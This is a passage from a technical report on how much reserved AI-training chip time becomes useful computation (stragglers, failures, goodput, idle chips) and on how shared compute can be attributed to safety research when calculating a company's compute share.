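Stragglers slowed 42.5% of the jobs by at least 10% and wasted 10.4% of the chip-hours across all jobs. More than a tenth of the jobs wasted at least 21.3% of their chip-hours, and about one in a hundred wasted at least 45%. Most steps within a slowed job were about equally slow, which suggests lasting causes rather than passing disturbances. Larger jobs showed no clear tendency to lose more, perhaps because engineers look after the largest jobs most closely.

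Faulty machines accounted for most of the slowdown in only 1.7% of the slowed jobs, although those jobs took about three times as long as they should have. Slow communication also had little effect, which Lin and colleagues attribute partly to ByteDance's well-provisioned network. It could have a much larger effect on a cluster with a weaker or shared network.

The most common cause they identified was an overloaded last pipeline stage, which explained most of the delay in 39.3% of the slowed jobs. This stage runs its share of the layers and also scores every word in the vocabulary as a possible next token. In a test with four stages of nine layers each, this scoring took more than nine times as long as an ordinary layer, and the last stage's forward pass took about twice as long as the average stage's. Moving layers to other stages by hand made the job 9.9% faster, but the last stage was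 still the slowest because a developer can only move whole layers.

Differences in text length affected 21.4% of the slowed jobs. ByteDance's software filled each micro-batch to the same number of tokens, but the arithmetic needed for attention grows with the square of a text's length. One text of 32,000 tokens needs 32 times as much of this arithmetic as 32 texts of 1,000 tokens. Sharing out the texts by estimated calculation time made one such job process 23.9% more text per second.

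The problem grows with context length. *ByteScale* (2025) describes a step on 1,024 chips with contexts of up to 2 million tokens. One worker finished after 1 minute 41 seconds, then waited for another, which finished at 4 minutes 32 seconds. When the texts were divided better, the whole step took 2 minutes 37 seconds.

Another cause was garbage collection, in which Python pauses a program to free memory it no longer needs. A pause can last hundreds of milliseconds. Each process paused at a different time, so in a large job one paused process often held up the rest. Making all processes pause together, once every 500 steps, sped up one job by 12.6%. Few teams at ByteDance had adopted this fix, because each had to find a suitable interval for its own job.

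The 10.4% covers only 38.2% of the jobs and 56.4% of the chip-hours, because Lin and colleagues had to drop jobs that restarted more than 15 times, had damaged records or were poorly reproduced by the simulator. They also couldn't detect a straggler inside a group of chips that share a layer, and think they may have underestimated the problem. All the jobs were pretraining and none used expert parallelism, so the study provides little evidence about two large sources of uneven load in current training.

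The figure also excludes ordinary pipeline idling and communication, since the simulated job without stragglers still has both. The losses therefore compound. Suppose stragglers waste 10.4% of a run's chip time, the pipeline is idle for 19% of the remainder, and exposed communication takes 5% of what is left. The chips calculate for the remaining 69% of the time. If they reach 58% of peak while calculating, MFU is 40%, the rate assumed for the invented company.

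A rate of 58% is plausible because chips spend much of their working time on something other than large matrix multiplications. NVIDIA measured these multiplications at about 70% of execution time in the 405-billion-parameter Llama model and under 50% in DeepSeek-V3.

### Overloaded experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, the text itself determines how much work each chip gets. If the router sends many tokens to the same expert, the chip that holds it falls behind. *INTELLECT-3* tracks this with a measure called MaxViolation:

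MaxViolation = (highest load − average load) / average load

If the busiest expert receives 50% more tokens than average, MaxViolation is 0.5. If each chip holds one expert and calculation time is proportional to tokens, the chips would spend an average of a third of that layer's time waiting (0.5/1.5).

Developers usually hold several experts on each chip, so an overloaded expert does less harm if the others on its chip have little work. Jin and colleagues therefore balance the load across chips rather than across individual experts. During training they penalise the router for uneven choices, and they drop some tokens when a chip has too many. Dropping tokens saves chip time but may harm the model, because those tokens skip a calculation they should have had. NVIDIA's software can instead copy a popular expert to chips with spare capacity.

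### Long answers in reinforcement learning

The largest reported losses come from reinforcement learning. A step begins with the rollout, in which the model writes answers to a batch of problems. In the simplest arrangement, the update can't start until the last answer is complete.

*RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) timed each stage of a reinforcement-learning step for a 14-billion-parameter model on 32 chips. Generating answers (the rollout) took 66–72% of the step, scoring them 5–13% and updating the model 21–23%. Three-quarters of the answers were at most about 750 to 1,100 tokens long, depending on the task, but the longest reached 16,000. Chips that finished their own answers early soon sat idle until the whole batch was done.

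Other measurements agree that the rollout dominates but differ on the idle time:

| Source | Rollout's part of the step | Idle time during the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| *History Rhymes* (2025) | 84–91%; over 95% with answers of 32,000 tokens or more | about 76% for the chip that finished first |
| *BubbleSpec* (2026) | often over 70% | can exceed 60%, including chips that are only lightly used |
| *TAILROLL* (2026) | 50–76% | 17–57% |

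The idle figures measure different things. *History Rhymes* reports idle time for the worst-placed chip, and *BubbleSpec* counts time in which chips still did some work. *TAILROLL* gives the fraction of total time that the chips generating answers stood idle, which is the most useful measure for accounting. If the same chips handle the whole step, its ranges imply a loss of between 9% and 43% of all chip time. All these papers propose ways to reduce idle time, so the researchers had a reason to choose workloads with plenty of it.

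Uneven answer lengths make the problem hard to avoid. In a batch of 512 answers that *SortedRL* (2026) examined, 80% finished within 3,000 tokens, while 5% could run up to the limit. A developer can't simply discard the long answers, because hard problems tend to need them.

One solution is to let chips begin the next batch without waiting. Some answers then come from an older version of the model than the one being trained. Gao and colleagues argue that this often makes the result less accurate. Their own method postpones problems that produce long answers and later runs them together in a separate batch. This reordering made training 1.48 times as fast in one test. The complete system was 2.03 to 2.56 times as fast as veRL, a widely used training program.

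A twofold difference in speed matters for compute shares. Two laboratories could run the same safety experiment, train on the same answers and perform nearly the same FLOP, yet one would report twice the chip-hours because its chips spent more time waiting. A high share in chip-hours may partly reflect poor scheduling. (Who should bear the cost of the wasted hours is a matter for the attribution rule.)

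### How profilers divide a step

A profiler is a program that records when each operation on a chip starts and ends. To divide a step into parts, it places the operations on a common timeline and classifies each moment. A moment counts as calculation if the chip is calculating, even if data is also moving. It counts as exposed communication if only data is moving, and as idle time if nothing is happening. The parts add up to the whole step, but the boundaries between them are less clear than they look in a table.

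The main difficulty is that the time recorded for an exchange includes the wait for other chips. Suppose one chip is ready at once, the last chip is ready 80 milliseconds later, and the transfer then takes 20 milliseconds. The first chip's profiler records 100 milliseconds of communication, although a faster network could shorten only the last 20. Lin and colleagues separated waiting from transfer by counting transfer time only from the moment the last chip was ready. This requires records from every chip and closely synchronised clocks.

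Jiang and colleagues met this problem when a large job slowed down over time because its chips were starting the gradient exchange at increasingly different times. Garbage collection and some other operations in the forward pass were delaying different chips by varying amounts. The extra time appeared to be communication, since the forward pass, backward pass and update took no longer than before, but the network had not slowed down. *ZipCCL* (2026) notes a similar problem in expert parallelism, where chips with overloaded experts start the all-to-all late, which makes uneven calculation hard to separate from communication.

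Communication that overlaps with calculation also takes up chip time, because it slows the calculation. *Chopper* (2025) compared chips performing the same calculation and found that a few with almost no overlapping communication finished 15–20% sooner than the typical chip. A profiler counts the extra time on the other chips as calculation, so if it reports 5% exposed communication, a perfect network would save more than 5%.

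Measuring also takes time. *DMuon-2* rescales its timings to match steps run without the profiler, because the profiler slowed the job. Jiang and colleagues recorded only selected parts of the program, which slowed it so little that they could leave the timer on during real training.

Traffic figures are a poor substitute for timing how long chips wait. *NIXT* (2026) found that in a job with a 340-billion-parameter model on 2,048 chips, 70.4% of the data exchanged travelled through network cards and 29.6% over the fast links between neighbouring chips. If the fast links carry ten times as much data per second, the network cards account for about 96% of the transfer time. Neither the share of traffic nor the share of transfer time shows how much of that time the chips spent waiting.

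Cloud companies often can't look inside their customers' jobs and see only the network traffic. *LLMPrism* (2025) shows that they can reconstruct a timeline for each chip from this traffic, because every training step ends with a burst of data-parallel messages. The method treats the gaps between messages as calculation, so it would count a chip that stood idle during a gap as working.

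## How much is lost to failures, restarts and idle machines?

Chips wait during each training step, and sometimes the whole run stops. In most large runs, every chip works on the same step, so when one breaks, the others sit idle until the job restarts. Goodput is the share of reserved chip time during which a run makes progress that isn't later lost. Some companies call a similar measure effective training time.

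A training run can continue after a failure because the training program regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's parameters and everything else the job needs to resume. The job reloads the latest checkpoint and repeats the steps done after it was saved. The time lost to an interruption is therefore the time until someone notices it, the time to find working machines and restart, and the time spent repeating steps.

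A failure can take a while to notice. *Mycroft* (2025), a paper on tracing communication faults, describes "gray failures", in which training halts without an obvious alert and the chips may sit idle until someone discovers the problem. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an example from the AI company Reflection, where a software bug meant that a broken network card left a job hanging until a timer shut it down.

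### How often to save a checkpoint

Saving too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after each failure. Suppose that saving pauses training for w minutes, the job saves every T minutes, and it fails once every F minutes on average. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints, so

share of time lost ≈ w/T + T/(2F) + restart time/F

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the standard rule, known as the Young–Daly formula:

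T = √(2wF)

F depends on the size of the job. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, studied 11 months of records from two Meta clusters with about 16,000 and 8,000 chips. The larger one had 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days, and the smaller one 2.34. Each server holds eight chips, so at the higher rate a job on 4,096 chips would fail every 7.2 hours. The same rate gives their projections of 1.8 hours for 16,384 chips and 14 minutes for 131,072. (They also report 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 chips, which doesn't fit, since the rate implies about 29 hours.)

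The next table applies their formula for productive time, which is slightly more exact than the sum above, to the larger cluster. It assumes five-minute restarts and no queueing.

| Chips | Pause for each save | Best interval | Productive time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 5 minutes | 66 minutes | 85% |
| 4,096 | 10 seconds | 12 minutes | 96% |
| 12,000 | 5 minutes | 38 minutes | 74% |
| 12,000 | 10 seconds | 7 minutes | 92% |

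Shorter pauses for saving checkpoints take up less training time per save and allow more frequent saves. Developers shorten them by copying the checkpoint into the server's ordinary memory, then writing it to storage while training continues. Reflection used this method to save 7.7 terabytes every 250 steps during pretraining and 14.5 terabytes every two steps during reinforcement learning.

### What large runs have reported

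The best-known figures come from Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of pretraining on about 16,000 chips. Meta had planned 47 of them, for maintenance or changes to the run. The other 419 were unexpected, one about every 3.1 hours. The paper attributes 58.7% of these to faulty GPUs, but the counts in its table add up to 268 of 419, or 64%.

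Despite these interruptions, Meta reports effective training time above 90%. If that figure holds for the 54 days, losses totaled less than 130 hours, an average of under 17 minutes per interruption. Automation kept losses this low, and staff had to do significant manual work only three times.

Reflection did less well at first. Its pretraining run on 6,144 chips took 21.9 days, with a goodput of 77.0%. The cluster spent 1.7 of those days on other work, so that time wasn't lost to the company. Excluding it, goodput was about 83%. The run restarted 103 times, or once every 1,200 chip-days, compared with once every 1,900 for Llama 3, counting its planned stops.

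Each restart also lost more time, about 47 minutes on average. The median restart took 9.7 minutes to reach its first new step, so most of the loss must have come from repeated work and a few long outages. Several power failures took down all of Reflection's machines at once. For the last fifth of the steps, the company relaunched the job with better fault detection, different alert thresholds and a new checkpoint interval, and goodput rose to 92.3%.

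According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), ByteDance's ByteRobust system has the highest figure, at 97% over three months on 9,600 chips, and detected 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 hidden ones in that period. These can't all have interrupted a single run, because the 3% of time lost would allow only about five seconds for each. The count probably covers many jobs, or includes faults that didn't stop training.

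Failures also tend to come from a few bad machines. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes 73 days of training on 504 chips in 63 servers. Three of the servers accounted for more than half of the times engineers excluded a server from a session. At Meta, Kokolis and colleagues identified 40 such "lemon" servers. Those in the larger cluster made up 1.2% of it but were involved in 13% of its daily jobs. Removing the lemons cut the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more chips from 14% to 4%. A company's goodput can therefore change a lot within a few months, even if its chips and research stay the same.

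### Does waiting in a queue count?

These percentages are not strictly comparable, because companies differ in which time they count. Kokolis and colleagues divide productive time by all the time a job was running or waiting in the queue. *MoFa* (2025), a model for predicting the length of training runs, leaves out queue time on the grounds that pretraining has priority. It counts the first start-up, recovery from faults and saving checkpoints as lost time.

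Queues matter most to developers who share a cluster. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) gives effective pretraining times of 36 and 49 days for two open models and says the actual times were somewhat longer. Hardware failures interrupted the runs, and someone had to submit a new job by hand after each error. Once the cluster had opened to other users, the new job also had to wait until enough servers were free.

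Queueing should not count as a loss when measuring a compute share. A waiting job delays its team but uses no chip-hours, and the chips it is waiting for are usually busy with someone else's work. Chips that no job holds count toward the whole cluster's idle time.

The figures for productive time are also less certain than they look. Kokolis and colleagues estimated that about 90% of the time in their largest long-running jobs was productive, but they could not reliably track restart and checkpoint times across the cluster. They assumed that each took five minutes and that every job saved checkpoints at the best interval. Reflection's figures are more reliable because its software labels each phase of the training program and adds up the time automatically.

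### From reserved to useful compute

The losses multiply. Suppose that 95% of the chips a company pays for are available to a run, while the rest are broken, under repair or kept as spares. If the available chips make lasting progress 90% of the time and reach an MFU of 40% while they train, the run gets

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.40 = 34%

of the calculation that all the chips could have done at peak rate.

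Of the 504,000 chip-hours reserved for the invented company's final run, 478,800 would be on working chips and 430,900 would produce lasting progress, equivalent to 172,400 hours at peak rate. The first section's table gave 201,600 because it listed idle and failed hours on a separate line. If those losses are instead counted in the final run's hours, safety's share of research FLOP rises from 6.25% to 7.0%. The share would stay at 6.25% if the experiments lost the same fraction of their time, because equal percentage losses don't change a share.

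The steps of the chain must neither overlap nor leave gaps, and Reflection's run shows how a gap can appear. After a restart, the job took a median of 34 minutes to get back to 90% of its normal MFU, and in 19 cases it crashed again before it fully recovered. Goodput counts this slow period as productive because the training steps are kept. Multiplying the 77.0% goodput by the steady MFU of 21% therefore gives 16% of peak, which is too high. Using the average MFU of 18%, which includes the slow periods, gives the correct 14%.

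Beam's parameter and token counts provide a check on the 14% from the chain. The model has 23.4 billion active parameters and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its chips could have done 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 21.9 days at their 16-bit peak. By this count, training used 13% of that capacity.

That is nearly the same as the 6ND figure for DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. But Reflection used 3.2 million chip-hours for Beam, while DeepSeek reported 2.7 million on chips with less than half the peak 16-bit speed. DeepSeek's use of 8-bit numbers explains part of the difference, and its total may leave out time lost to interruptions. An outsider who assumed the same utilisation when converting both totals to FLOP would conclude that Beam took well over twice as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.

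Spare chips complicate the first step of the chain. Reflection used 64 of the 72 chips in each rack, so its 6,144 training chips sat in racks that held 6,912. The other 768 ran less important jobs and were available to replace failed chips. Because they did other work, the pretraining run's total should include at most the compute lost by interrupting that work. If they had been idle, it would be reasonable to count them as part of the run.

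### Failed jobs and idle chips across a cluster

A company that wants to know what its whole cluster did will usually start with the log from its scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs. This log can be misleading in several ways. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) analyses six months of logs from two clusters at Shanghai AI Laboratory, with 4,704 chips in total. The logs cover only development because the laboratory served its users from a separate cluster.

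In the newer of the two clusters, pretraining made up 3.2% of jobs but took 94.0% of GPU time, while evaluation made up 92.9% of jobs and took 0.8%. A classification of work therefore has to weight each job by its chip-hours, because an unweighted random sample of jobs would make it look as if the laboratory spent nearly all its effort on evaluation.

About 40% of the jobs failed, and jobs that finished normally used only 20–30% of GPU resources. The remaining 70–80% was not all wasted. A pretraining job that runs for a week, saves its progress and then crashes is logged as failed, although nearly all its work survives. Pretraining took 94% of the newer cluster's time, so most of the time spent on unfinished jobs there probably went to work that was saved.

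Meta's logs show the same pattern. Hardware failures hit 0.2% of the jobs in the larger cluster, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of GPU time. Much less than that was lost, because checkpoints saved most of the work. Meta limited each job to seven days, so a long training run appears in the log as a series of jobs, and anyone measuring its compute must add them together.

One team's failure can also waste another team's hours. When a large, important job restarts, the scheduler may take chips from smaller jobs, which lose any unsaved work. Kokolis and colleagues estimate that these interruptions accounted for 16% of the chip time lost to hardware failures in the larger cluster. In one case, a job on 1,024 chips failed and restarted 35 times, interrupting other jobs 548 times. If safety experiments have low priority, some of the final run's losses will appear in the safety team's chip-hours.

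Even busy clusters have idle chips. Meta's two clusters averaged 83% and 85% utilisation, although they had more work waiting than they could run. Chips may be under repair, or the free ones may be too scattered for the next large job. On a cluster of 16,000 chips, 17% idle is about 2,700, more than the 2,048 that DeepSeek used to train V3.

### Preparatory and abandoned runs

Goodput measures losses within a run, but developers also use chip-hours on runs that never become part of a released model. Open developers provide the most detailed accounts of these runs. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) argued that reporting only the final run gives an incomplete picture, and found that development took about half of all compute for a series of models.

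Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, repeated the exercise for Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. They count as development all the searches for good settings, the tests of data mixtures, the comparisons with and without some ingredient, and the failed runs. Together these took 82.2% of 8.34 million chip-hours:

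| Stage | Chip-hours (millions) | Part spent on development |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4.07 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2.48 | 97.5% |
| Training on worked examples | 0.30 | 92.9% |
| Training on preferred answers | 0.07 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning: updating the model | 0.50 | 92.9% |
| Reinforcement learning: generating answers | 0.91 | 91.3% |
| All stages | 8.34 | 82.2% |

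Mid-training is a later stage of training on carefully chosen text. The total excludes another 4.9 million hours that the institute spent generating synthetic data on AMD processors, since those hours are not directly comparable.

The earlier study found about one hour of development for each hour of final training. For Olmo 3, the figure was 4.6 hours. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of stages, since each one needs its own experiments. The number of stages can't be the whole explanation, because development took 68.5% of the hours even in pretraining alone. The final run may also take a smaller share of the hours in a small model family than in a very large one, although Epoch AI found a similar pattern in company-wide spending.

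We can't tell from these figures how much compute was wasted, because Morrison and colleagues don't separate failed runs from planned experiments. The final runs may also have included waste. During reinforcement learning for the reasoning models, the chips that updated the model were idle about 75% of the time while they waited for answers. For the larger reasoning model, this idle time came to roughly 20,600 of the 95,900 chip-hours in this stage, or 21%.

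### Why experiments use chips less well

Epoch AI attributes the lower utilisation of experiments to waiting between runs, failed jobs, debugging and other idle time. These matter so much partly because many jobs are short. The median GPU job at Shanghai AI Laboratory lasted two minutes, and many errors occurred near the start. Five minutes of loading and preparation takes up a seventh of a 35-minute job but a negligible share of a week-long one.

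Many research jobs also include work that GPUs don't do. When the laboratory tested a model on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, loading the model and preparing the data took 29.5% of the time. Checking whether the model's programs worked took another 19.0%. The job reserved the GPUs throughout but ran the model on them for only about half the time.

Tuning also reduces wasted chip time. Reflection's engineers found that one small operation was crowding out communication between chips, and replacing it made each pretraining step 10% shorter. Such an improvement justifies weeks of an engineer's time on a run of 3.2 million chip-hours, but a researcher testing an idea on eight chips overnight has little reason to look for it.

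Hardware failures rarely affect small experiments. At the failure rate of Meta's larger cluster, a job on eight chips would fail about once in 154 days. A final run can therefore have lower goodput than a small experiment, but it can still do more calculation per reserved hour because its MFU is higher.

Olmo 3's energy use provides some evidence on the size of the gap. Development took 82.2% of the chip-hours and 80.9% of the GPU energy, so an average hour of development used about 8% less energy than an hour of final training. Power is only a rough guide to useful calculation, since a chip also draws power while it does repeated or badly organised work. Still, the difference is much smaller than the factor of two assumed for the invented company. A factor of two may be too large for a developer whose experiments are long training runs.

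Goodput is also harder to define for an experiment than for a final run. A final run's progress remains in the released model, but an experiment may succeed by showing that an idea doesn't work, after which the team deletes everything it trained. A run that crashed because of a typo leaves just as little behind. No one can tell the two apart from a log of chip-hours unless the researchers record why each run ended.

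## How should shared compute and overhead be charged to a task?

A company has to know which jobs used its chip-hours before it can charge them to safety research or any other purpose. A scheduler log records how many chips each job held, for how long, and usually which account submitted it. According to CSET, many large companies also have systems that label chip use by project. Once the company has decided which projects count as safety work, it can add up their chip-hours.

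### Budgets and records of use

A team's quota is easier to look up than its jobs, but it is a budget and doesn't measure use. *DeepShare* (2026), a paper on scheduling AI jobs, explains that operators commonly divide shared GPU clusters into parts with fixed quotas, which makes it hard for one team to use another's idle chips. Credits have the same limitation. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* reports that OpenAI's researchers must apply to top executives for computing "credits". A list of the credits granted would include any that executives approved for jobs a team never ran.

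Suppose the invented company from the first section gives its safety team a quota of 1,000 of its 10,000 chips, and the team's jobs use 84,000 chip-hours in the week, an average of 500 chips. The company could say that safety gets 10% of its compute, based on the quota, although the team used only 5%.

Scheduler logs can also overstate use, because a job may hold chips without running anything on them. This happens often in notebooks, where researchers write and run code a piece at a time. *NotebookOS* (2025) found that chips reserved for notebook sessions were idle over 81% of the time, and that nearly 70% of them did nothing for their entire session.

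Jobs without a project label, or tag, cause a different error. Suppose that of the invented company's 840,000 research chip-hours, 63,000 are tagged as safety, 609,000 are tagged as other work, and 168,000 have no tag. Safety's share is 7.5% if the company counts the untagged hours as other work and 9.4% if it leaves them out. The share could be as high as 27.5% if all the untagged hours were safety work. The true figure, given in the first section, was 10%, which can't be worked out from these tags.

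A default label can hide the fact that costs haven't been assigned to a team. In *Who Pays for the KV Cache?*, Urista (2026) constructs a month of bills for a cluster where each copy of a model runs as several linked programs. Only the lead program carries the team's name, so 66% of the bill has no owner. When the accounting software falls back on another label that every program has, the unowned share drops to about 4%, but 61% of the bill is then assigned to "vllm", which is the name of the model-serving software rather than a team.

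*How to Build a Generative AI Cost and Usage Tracker*, a guide from the FinOps Foundation, an industry group for managing cloud costs, warns that teams may also apply the wrong tags, by mistake or on purpose. It suggests separate billing accounts when a company can't enforce tags. Separate accounts would reduce the untagged hours, but a team could still run the wrong kind of job from its account.

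### Hours on different chips

The company then has to convert different types of chip to one unit, such as the H100-equivalents that Epoch AI calculates from peak 8-bit rates. The conversion matters most when teams use different hardware. If the safety team ran its 84,000 chip-hours on H100s and everyone else ran the other 756,000 research hours on GB200s, safety would have 10% of the unconverted hours. Its share would be only 4.2% in H100-equivalents, because each GB200 counts as 2.53 H100s.

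Converting by price gives nearly the same answer in this case. Epoch AI cites August 2025 rental prices of $3.30 an hour for a GB200 and $1.30 for an H100, a ratio of 2.54. Converting by power would put safety's share at 7.2%, because a server with GB200s draws only 1.44 times as much power per chip as one with H100s.

Peak rates also don't reflect differences in memory. Epoch AI counts the H200 as one H100 because both have the same peak rate, but the H200 rented for $1.60, 23% more than the H100, probably because its memory is larger and faster, which helps when a model generates text. A company could instead measure how fast its own jobs run on each chip. This would be more precise than using a fixed conversion factor, but the company would need a separate factor for each kind of job, and others would find the results harder to check.

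### When losses cancel out

Some reserved chip time goes to waiting, failures and repeated work. Whether this changes a compute share depends on how evenly the losses fall. If safety jobs hold a fraction s of the chip-hours and turn a fraction g of them into useful work, while other jobs turn a fraction h into useful work, then

safety's share of useful compute = sg / (sg + (1 − s)h)

If safety jobs and other jobs use their time equally well (g = h), safety's share of useful compute equals its share of chip-hours, s. If safety jobs use 60% of their time well and other jobs use 90%, a 10% share of chip-hours becomes a 6.9% share of useful compute.

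Small experiments have several disadvantages that the last section described, but they don't lose more time at every stage. Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, split the efficiency of Google's TPUs into three factors, which they multiply together:

- Scheduling goodput measures how much of the time jobs have all the chips they need.
- Runtime goodput is the part of that time in which a job makes progress that it keeps.
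- Program goodput compares the time the model's arithmetic would take at peak speed with the time it really takes.

Wongpanich and colleagues found that scheduling goodput was above 95% for jobs of every size and lowest for medium-sized ones. Google's scheduler avoids interrupting very large jobs because restarting them uses a lot of resources. Very small jobs tend to finish before anything interrupts them, and new chips are easy to find for them. Training also had higher runtime goodput than serving users. A company should therefore measure losses separately for each purpose, because applying one fleet-wide average to every purpose would leave each purpose's share unchanged and hide these differences.

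### Who pays for idle chips?

The invented company also had 168,000 idle or failed chip-hours. Assume they were all idle. The safety team's jobs held 500 of its 1,000 chips on average, so half of the idle hours were on chips set aside for safety. The company could deal with them in several ways:

| Treatment of idle hours | Chip-hours charged to safety | Safety's share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
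| Keep them on a separate line | 84,000 | 5.0% |
| Leave them out of the base | 84,000 | 5.6% |
| Spread them in proportion to use | 93,300 | 5.6% |
| Split them evenly among the four uses | 126,000 | 7.5% |
| Charge them to whoever reserved the chips | 168,000 | 10.0% |

Each purpose's share of compute is the same whether idle time is excluded or divided among purposes in proportion to their use, because dividing it this way increases every purpose's total by the same percentage.

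When Google divides its data centres' emissions among services and customers, it assigns the energy used by idle machines according to the capacity each service has bought, even if the service doesn't use it. Google Cloud's *Carbon Footprint reporting methodology* explains that machines often stand idle because someone wants capacity ready for sudden demand. Google assigns the energy used to run programs according to each service's processor use, and the energy for cooling and lighting according to each machine's total energy use.

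*FaasMeter* (2024), a system that measures the energy use of small cloud programs, splits idle power evenly among them. An even split is hard to defend for a compute share because the result depends on how many uses the company lists. In the example, safety's share would fall from 7.5% to 7.0% if the company listed five uses instead of four.

Charging idle chips to the team that reserved them makes sense if nobody else could have used them, since the company gave up other uses of those chips. But it also lets a company meet a target by reserving more chips for its safety team than the team's staff can use. A company that reports the share of compute reserved for safety should therefore also report the share that safety jobs used.

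Some idle time doesn't show up in a scheduler log. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) separates chips that no job holds from chips that a job holds but isn't using, which appear as busy in the log. To find these, a company has to monitor the chips themselves. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) describes checking utilisation every minute and calling a machine idle once it has stayed below 5% for 30 minutes. Under that definition, a machine that repeatedly worked for 5 minutes and then waited for 20 would never count as idle.

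### Several teams on one chip

Companies often run a model on a server that answers many users' requests at once, and safety and capability researchers may share one. Urista tested ways of dividing the cost of such a server among four simulated groups of users on one H100. One group sent prompts of 600–1,400 tokens and received answers of 16–64 tokens. Its share of the cost was 16.5–18.9% when the cost was divided by tokens, but only 4.7–5.3% when the cost of each moment was divided equally among the requests in progress.

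Counting tokens and counting time give different shares because a model can read many tokens of a prompt together but writes its answer one token at a time. A safety team that has a model read long transcripts and give brief verdicts would therefore have a larger share by tokens than by time. The size of the difference is uncertain because Urista ran only one two-minute test at each level of traffic, with a small model.

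Monitoring the chip doesn't settle how to charge for shared compute. Measured utilisation stayed at 97–99% while completed requests rose from 3.7 to 26.9 per second. At low traffic, another team's requests would have added almost nothing to the chip-hours. One could argue that this team should be charged almost nothing, or that everyone who used the server should be charged a share of its chip-hours.

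### Who pays for the base model?

The same disagreement arises over the base model, which involves much more compute. Suppose training a base model takes 100 units of compute. Safety researchers working alone could have used a smaller model that took 40, but the capability teams needed the full one. Direct compute, used by jobs that serve only one purpose, adds 10 units for safety and 50 for capabilities, for a total of 160.

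The simplest approach is to charge the whole base model to capabilities, which leaves safety with its 10 direct units. There are four other common rules:

- The **proportional rule** divides joint compute by some measure of use. If the measure is direct compute, safety has 10 of the 60 direct units, so it pays a sixth of the base model, or 16.7 units.
- The **marginal rule** charges a purpose for the compute the company would have saved without it. The capability teams would have needed the full model anyway, so safety pays nothing for it.
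- The **stand-alone rule** charges a purpose what it would have needed by itself, which is 40 units for safety.
- The **Shapley rule**, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s, imagines the purposes joining the project one at a time. Each pays for the compute it adds, averaged over every possible order.

If safety joins first, it adds a model costing 40 units. If it joins after capabilities, the full model already exists and safety adds nothing. Its Shapley charge is therefore

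½ × 40 + ½ × 0 = 20

Capabilities add 100 units if they join first, or 60 if they join second and the company has to replace the smaller model with the full one. Capabilities are charged the average, 80, and the two charges add up to the 100 units the full model uses. This is the same as splitting the first 40 units evenly, because both purposes need them, and charging the other 60 to capabilities, because only capabilities need them.

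The next table gives safety's share of the 160 units under each rule. The last two columns show the share if the company relabels 10 units of direct capability compute as safety, or if it says that the safety team on its own would have needed an 80-unit model instead of a 40-unit one.

| Rule | Original case | 10 units relabelled | Stand-alone model costs 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to capabilities | 6.25% | 12.5% | 6.25% |
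| Marginal | 6.25% | 12.5% | 6.25% |
| Proportional to direct compute | 16.7% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| Shapley | 18.75% | 25% | 31.25% |
| Stand-alone | 31.25% | 37.5% | 56.25% |

Under some of these rules, the charges don't sum to the base model's compute. The marginal rule charges 0 units to safety and 60 to capabilities, leaving 40 unassigned. The stand-alone rule charges them 40 and 100, which is 40 more than the model used. If the company published both stand-alone shares, it would report 31.25% of its compute as safety and 93.75% as capabilities.

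### Fairness, data and manipulation

There is no agreed test of fairness. *FAIR-Compute* (2026), a study of public computing facilities, found that different people involved judged fairness by scientific merit, what each party had paid, equal access or national priorities. A weaker test is that no purpose should be charged less than its marginal cost, because others would then subsidise it, or more than its stand-alone cost, because running it separately would then cost less. In this case, that test allows safety's share to be anywhere between 6.25% and 31.25%.

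The proportional rule can fail this test. If safety and capabilities each had 50 units of direct compute, each would be charged 50 units for the base model, although safety could have trained its own with 40. The rule also adds no information about safety's share, because the 16.7% is safety's share of direct compute and would be the same with the base model left out.

Dividing shared compute among tasks according to how much each one uses has the advantage of needing only usage records. Google Cloud uses a version of this method for internal software that many services share, dividing the software's energy use among the services according to how much each one uses it. Where the usage records are too poor, Google Cloud relies on what the services charge one another.

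The Shapley and stand-alone rules depend on how much compute it would have taken to train a model that nobody trained. Some safety researchers could work on another developer's free model, which would put their stand-alone compute at zero and safety's Shapley share at 6.25%. Others study behaviour that appears only in the strongest models, so they would need all 100 units, and safety's Shapley share would be 37.5%. The company can choose a convenient figure within this range, and an outsider would struggle to prove it wrong.

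Shapley shares also depend on how many purposes the company lists. If it added serving customers as a third purpose that needs the full model, three purposes would split the first 40 units and safety's share would fall to 14.6%. If it instead divided safety into two teams that each needed the smaller model, their combined share would rise to 22.9%.

The proportional rule is more vulnerable to false labels. Relabelling 10 units as safety raises safety's share by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.25 under the other rules, because part of the base model's compute is charged to safety along with each relabelled unit.

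The marginal rule seems best for a pledge to make an extra effort on safety. The company would have trained the base model anyway, so charging part of that training to safety would raise the reported share without any new safety work. A company that trained a model specifically for safety research would still count all of that training compute. The marginal rule is less suitable for dividing a bill, because it may leave some of the shared cost unassigned to any task.

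### Lessons from carbon accounting

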